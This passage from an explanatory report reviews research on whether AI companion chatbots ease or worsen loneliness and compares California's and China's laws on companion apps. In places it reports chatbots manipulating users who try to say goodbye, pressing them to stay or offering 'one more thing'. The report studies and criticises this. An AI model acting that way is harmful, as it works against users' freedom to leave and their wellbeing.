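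*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan the researchers wrote before the trial, describes two ways AI conversations might do harm. They could encourage people to dwell on their problems or replace time with others. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second explanation, although people in low spirits also go out less. Fréget told Fortune that a conversation with an AI might reinforce grievances and leave someone slightly less inclined to call a friend.

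Nobody told the control group to think about their feelings, goals and worries every day, so if dwelling on problems caused the harm, a paper diary might have had the same effect as the chatbot. In the Canadian trial, chatbot users did no worse than a group who kept a journal. Repeating the French trial with a third group that keeps a diary would show how much of the harm comes from the AI.

### Following users for a year

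Trials rarely last longer than a few weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys that follow people without assigning them to groups. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys over 12 months, and 979 completed all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as companionship.

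Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but people who used chatbots more did not go on to feel significantly less connected. The evidence that loneliness draws people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

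Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the other 331, the number whose descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots included companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, so someone who first tries a chatbot out of curiosity can come to use it as a companion.

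How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. But those who were using them more intensively a year later spent less time with other people in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower wellbeing. This is the displacement that Turkle feared. The estimated effect of this route is the product of the two links, both in standard deviations:

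−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If both links are causal, someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing only 0.02 of a standard deviation lower because of lost time with people. Even that may overstate the chatbots' effect. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, and they linked it to chatbot use and wellbeing from that same survey. They therefore cannot tell whether users saw less of their friends because they had a chatbot or turned to the chatbot because they were seeing less of their friends. Also, only 37% of the original participants returned, and those with lower wellbeing were more likely to do so. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not correct for differences they had not measured.

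### How heavy users can be lonelier without the app causing it

Suppose 200 people have a companion app that has no effect on loneliness, and half of them have recently moved to a new city. The newcomers are more likely to be lonely, and they also have more empty evenings to fill with the app.

| | Newcomers | Settled residents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy users | 60 | 20 |
| Share who are lonely, whether or not they use the app heavily | 70% | 20% |

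Of the 80 heavy users, 46 are lonely (42 newcomers and 4 settled residents), or 58%. Of the 120 light users, 44 are lonely (28 newcomers and 16 settled residents), or 37%. A survey would find heavy users much lonelier, although the app has had no effect on their loneliness.

Heavy use of the app could even be reducing loneliness. Suppose it lowers the share who are lonely from 70% to 60% among newcomers and from 20% to 15% among settled residents. Then 39 of the 80 heavy users (49%) would be lonely, compared with 37% of light users. The heavy users would still look worse off because a larger share of them are newcomers.

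Real users of companion apps differ from other people even before the app affects them. De Freitas cites a study of students who used Replika in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, but they cannot remove it, because people's circumstances change during a study. If Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, breaks up with her boyfriend in the second week, she may talk to her character more and be lonelier in the fourth week, and researchers could not tell why from her first-week answers.

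### Why a randomised trial can still mislead

Random assignment solves this problem, but it answers a slightly different question. A trial measures what happens when researchers ask people to talk with a chatbot, and most of those people would not have chosen to. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. If p is the share of participants who would choose a companion for themselves:

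average effect = p × (effect on those who would choose one) + (1 − p) × (effect on everyone else)

Suppose 10% of a trial's participants would choose a companion and become 5 points less lonely by using it, while everyone else finds the daily task a chore and becomes 1 point lonelier. The average effect is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.4, so the trial would correctly show that daily conversations made people slightly lonelier on average. A newspaper might then tell companion users that their apps are bad for them, when in this example those users benefit. A trial could also miss harm. If companions hurt only the people who would choose them, a trial made up mostly of indifferent participants would find almost no effect.

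Trials also leave out much of what makes a companion attractive. Mara chose her character's personality and has talked with it for months, often late at night, whereas participants in a trial get ten minutes a day with a chatbot the researchers picked. Recruiting people who already have companions does not fully solve this. The month-long study in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited such people but had them talk once a week with a generic "Study Bot".

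A better design would recruit people who are about to sign up for a companion app and randomly assign half of them to wait three months. Some of those waiting would probably download a rival app, but everyone in the comparison would want a companion, and those who didn't have to wait could choose one and use it as they pleased.

### Who seems most at risk, and who might benefit

Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that Character.AI users with small offline social networks had lower wellbeing when they sought emotional support from the chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that users who told the chatbots more personal things also had lower wellbeing, although confiding in people tends to have the opposite effect. Zhang calls this kind of company a "social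 snack", satisfying for a moment but not nourishing. But isolated people who confide in a chatbot may have more troubles to begin with, which could explain their lower wellbeing.

Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of the Replika users in their trial as psychologically vulnerable because of loneliness, low self-esteem, mental health conditions and similar signs. These users did not report a greater impact on their social lives than the other 47. With so few people, only a large difference would have been detectable.

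Attachment anxiety may matter more than loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano cite research in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people prone to becoming emotionally attached to others tended to be lonelier after four weeks with ChatGPT. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Loneliness Predicts AI Companion Intimacy* describes a survey of 277 companion users in which the link between loneliness and intimacy with the companion depended on users' attachment insecurity and age. These findings help identify who is likely to form a bond, but they are weaker evidence about who is harmed by one, since anxious people are often lonelier with or without a chatbot.

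Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. The trials described here did not recruit school-age teenagers, so their mild average results offer parents little reassurance. The Canadian students come closest in age, and two weeks with Sam did not make them less lonely. Younger teenagers are still learning how to make friends, and time away from other people might harm them more than it harms a 40-year-old with a settled social life. The lawsuits over Character.AI concern rare and extreme outcomes that a trial with a few hundred people would be very unlikely to detect.

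The case for companions is most plausible for isolated older adults. They have few visits from friends for a chatbot to displace, and someone of 85 who rarely leaves home cannot easily text a fellow student instead. Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian trial, said that companions might be valuable for more isolated people such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. Without a comparison group, such a decline is only suggestive, because people often join these programmes when they feel at their worst and would have improved anyway. The French trial was large enough to compare age groups, but its oldest planned group was everyone aged 55 and over, which includes many people with jobs, spouses and busy social lives.

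### How far this applies to visible characters

Replika was the only companion in these trials known for its animated figure, and Guingrich and Graziano describe the task simply as text chat. They compared Replika with word games rather than with a version that hid the figure, so the trial cannot show what the figure contributed. Jessie and Sam were text chatbots. The participants in France chose general AI tools such as ChatGPT, and those in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot that had at most a voice. The year-long studies covered chatbots in general and a mainly text-based service. Laura, the MIT exercise coach, was visible throughout a month-long trial, but its designers were studying exercise and the working alliance, not loneliness.

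The findings about time probably carry over best to visible characters, since an evening spent with a character is time away from friends whether or not the character has a face. The short-term relief should carry over too, because it came mostly from feeling heard, and a visible character can use the same caring words. The relief might be weaker if the face seems cold or makes the user feel watched, as some faces did in earlier experiments.

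A body could also change how much people use a companion. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent about 42% longer each day with the engaging voice than with text, although speaking may take longer than reading and typing. If an expressive face also led people to spend more time with a companion, it would increase whatever good or harm the conversations do. In the augmented reality study, students expected an empathetic chatbot beside them to do more good and more harm, but they had only imagined the relationship.

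Hiding a companion's figure from a random half of its users would test this directly. By the earlier formula, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations. The total, about 3,140, is more than three times the number who took part in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

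## Do reminders, usage limits and laws change how users respond?

Governments have started to regulate companion products before researchers have tested most of the remedies. Experiments have tested how people respond when they learn that they are talking to a machine, when a chatbot is less warm, and when it lets them leave without pressing them to stay. But the case for repeated reminders, time limits and age limits rests mainly on plausible reasoning.

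### What California and China require

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. *SB 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers AI systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must display a clear notice that it is artificial. Companies must also have a published procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referring the user to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

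A second law, SB 1119, will replace SB 243's rules for minors. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and introduces most of the stricter replacements on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It gives no date for the deletion, but California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion takes effect then, neither law will require periodic reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

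China's interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services, dated 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. According to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Providers may not pander to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships.

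| | SB 243 | SB 1119 | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Signed; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | In force |
| Telling users it is AI | If they would otherwise be misled, and always for known minors | Repeated notices for children | All users |
| Break reminders | Every three hours, for known minors | For children, with no set interval | Every two hours, for all users |
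| Time limits | None | For children, one hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes this | Optional, in a special mode for minors |
| Romance with minors | Measures against sexually explicit content | Measures against any romantic interest | No virtual partners |
| Notice before the service closes | None | None | Required where possible |

The penalties differ a great deal. Under SB 1119, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a violation affecting 1,000 children could cost a company $5 million. China's measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, even for violations that endanger someone's life or damage their health. But Chinese regulators can order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a popular app far more than the fine.

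### Telling users that the character is not human

A reminder that the character is artificial should help people who wrongly believe they are talking to a person. Its effect on Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, is less clear because she already knows this. In Blascovich's threshold model, a reminder can only weaken the belief that a person is in control, and Mara does not hold that belief. If human cues trigger social habits, a reminder should do little for anyone, because the voice and face return as soon as the pop-up closes. Under the three-factor theory, a reminder might help slightly more by prompting Mara to use what she knows about machines, though she would still want company.

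Most disclosure experiments told people what they were talking to only once, before the conversation. In the pooled virtual-reality studies, this affected social presence but had no significant effect on behaviour. People who knew that the chatbot Jessie was an AI still felt less lonely after talking to it, and others still replied when it tried to keep them from leaving. Disclosure therefore seems compatible with feeling comforted by a chatbot, but it offers little protection against pressure to stay.

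Reminding users that a character is artificial might even encourage them to confide in it, since people who thought the virtual interviewer Ellie was automated were less afraid of being judged. That is useful in a medical interview, but a lawmaker who wants reminders to weaken users' attachment to characters may find that they strengthen it.

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminders could also worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. The Independent explains that a user who is already upset must also face how separate they are from the chatbot they are confiding in. Laestadius said it would be a mistake to assume that compulsory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking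 to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

If users already know that the character is software, as this argument assumes, it is hard to see why a reminder would hurt them. The best explanation is probably that people can know something without having it in mind, as a widower knows his wife is dead but may still be hurt when a letter arrives in her name. But drawing attention to the truth might also weaken an unhealthy bond. The effect would then depend on the reminder's timing and wording, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on both. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want to know how reminders affect the growth of emotional dependence.

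The paper does not report an experiment, and the closest evidence that reminders cause harm is indirect. In one text-based study, people valued emotional support less once they learned that it came from AI. This suggests that a badly timed reminder could take away some comfort, a milder effect than causing distress.

Better wording may not be enough either. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre questions whether the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects users from the pitfalls of anthropomorphism. It suggests borrowing a technique used against misinformation, but concedes that even this may not override the deep tendency to anthropomorphize.

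SB 243's reminder to minors combines two messages, that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. If children used companions less after seeing it, researchers could not tell which message had worked. They could find out by randomly assigning users to see one message, the other, both or neither for several weeks, and measuring distress as well as time spent with the chatbot.

### Breaks and time limits

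A limit should help if time with a character replaces sleep or time with friends. How much it cuts depends on what the rule counts. Suppose a 15-year-old in California talks to a companion for 50 minutes before school, 90 minutes after school and 110 minutes at night:

Actual use: 50 + 90 + 110 = 250 minutes

Under SB 1119's default limits: 50 + 60 + 10 = 120 minutes

SB 243 would not require a break reminder on that day because no session lasts three hours, and China's two-hour rule would not require one either. SB 1119 would cut the child's use by more than half, but its daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so the child could spend another two hours on a different company's app.

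It is uncertain whether this would make the child happier. The French trial increased people's use and found harm, which gives some support to limits, but cutting off someone who is already attached could have a different effect. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the estimated loss of wellbeing from reduced contact with people was tiny, so even a large cut in use might bring adults little benefit by restoring that contact. The survey did not include children.

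The evidence is stronger for letting people leave when they want to. People who stayed after a manipulative reply to their goodbye did not stay because they enjoyed it, so users should lose very little if such replies are banned. China's measures come closest to such a ban. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there.

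SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging children from taking breaks. That clearly covers begging a child to stay, but it may not cover the most effective reply in the goodbye experiment, an offer to say "one more thing". Even that reply kept people in the chat only briefly, so a ban would protect users' freedom to leave more than it would reduce their loneliness.

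### Directing users to other people

A character cannot visit someone in danger, so all three sets of rules require some route to human help. China's measures go furthest, requiring providers to ask users for details such as a guardian or emergency contact when they register, and to contact that person if the user shows clear signs of suicide or another threat to life.

According to the text of SB 1119 that GovBuddy reproduces, a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. If the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. Some reports make SB 1119 sound less flexible. Lecher, for example, writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat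 of self-harm.

A chatbot that calls a parent could save a life, but children who expect the call might not confide in it, and then neither the chatbot nor the parent would know that something was wrong. None of the experiments on companions tested this trade-off.

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That number could rise because more users are in crisis or because the software has become better at recognising them, and it won't measure how many users contacted those services.

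For ordinary loneliness, the Canadian trial gives some reason to encourage people to contact each other, since texting a fellow student helped more than texting a chatbot. But the researchers supplied a willing student, whereas if an app suggests that Mara phone her sister, her sister may not answer. Researchers could test such suggestions by adding them to a random half of users' conversations and counting how often users then contact someone.

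### Making characters less humanlike

If human cues encourage people to bond with a character, removing some of them should weaken the bond. It may also remove what users came for. In the experiment that compared a caring companion with a formal assistant, about three quarters of the relief from loneliness disappeared with the warmth:

(8.7 − 2.1) / 8.7 ≈ 76%

How much users lose when a character is made less friendly depends on what the character is for. Users of the plain version of Laura, the MIT exercise coach, were about as active as users of the friendly version. A coach can probably be much less friendly and still work, but warmth is most of the benefit of a companion character.

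SB 1119 is more selective in protecting children, requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, flattering excessively, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A chatbot could avoid all of these and still respond attentively. This seems the most promising way to keep the benefits, but researchers would need to test whether children become less attached to such a chatbot. One reason to doubt it is that most participants in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rated GPT-4o as conscious even though it was instructed not to claim human characteristics.

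The law also requires memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. The closest test presented a chatbot as either a "Familiar" or a "Stranger", which is weak evidence of how users would respond if a companion's memory were switched off after months of use.

### Age limits

The main trials of companions did not recruit school-age children, so the argument for age limits is mostly precautionary. China's measures ban virtual partners and relatives for all minors and require a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other companions. The trials can't show how much harm such a ban prevents, or how many shy teenagers lose a useful place to practise conversation.

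An age limit also works only if the company knows the user's age. Grok's app accepted any date of birth a user typed. SB 1119 relies mainly on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which is harder to fake. A child who borrows a parent's phone may still pass as an adult, however. Companies that do not determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. A company like xAI would then have to stop Ani from flirting with adults too, so it has a strong reason to check users' ages.

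### Notice before a character changes or disappears

Warning attached users before an update would give them time to save their conversations, say goodbye or find companionship elsewhere. Negative posts rose more after Replika's unannounced change than after OpenAI's announced one, but the two cases differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the warning. A company could test the effect of advance notice more fairly by telling a random half of its users a month before an update and the other half a day before.

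China's measures require providers to tell users before they stop a service, though with no minimum notice period, or to announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible. The rule covers only the end of a service, so it would not have helped Replika's users in 2023, whose companions stayed online but behaved differently. A separate rule lets users copy and delete their chat histories, which could help them keep a record or rebuild a companion elsewhere. Neither California law requires notice of a change or a closure.

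### Whether a visible character changes the rules

Neither SB 243 nor China's measures on humanlike services impose extra duties on characters with a face or body. SB 243's definition mentions "anthropomorphic features" without specifying any, and China's measures apply equally to text, images, audio and video.

Appearance could still matter indirectly in California, because SB 243 requires its general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the character is human. A photorealistic woman on a video call might well mislead people, but an anime character like Ani is very unlikely to. Because the rule addresses deception rather than attachment, an adult who has fallen in love with Ani may never receive a notice, while someone who spends two minutes with a photorealistic character would.

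China may regulate visible characters separately. In April 2026 its internet regulator published draft rules on "digital humans", which Li (2026), in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, describes as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour. The regulator took comments until 6 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*). The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, place the draft between the rules on emotional conversation and the new standards for humanoid robots. They think regulators worry that the risks of humanlike AI grow and spread as it gains a visible figure and then a physical body. Controlled comparisons of characters with and without a body give this concern little support so far, though few lasted long enough for users to become attached.
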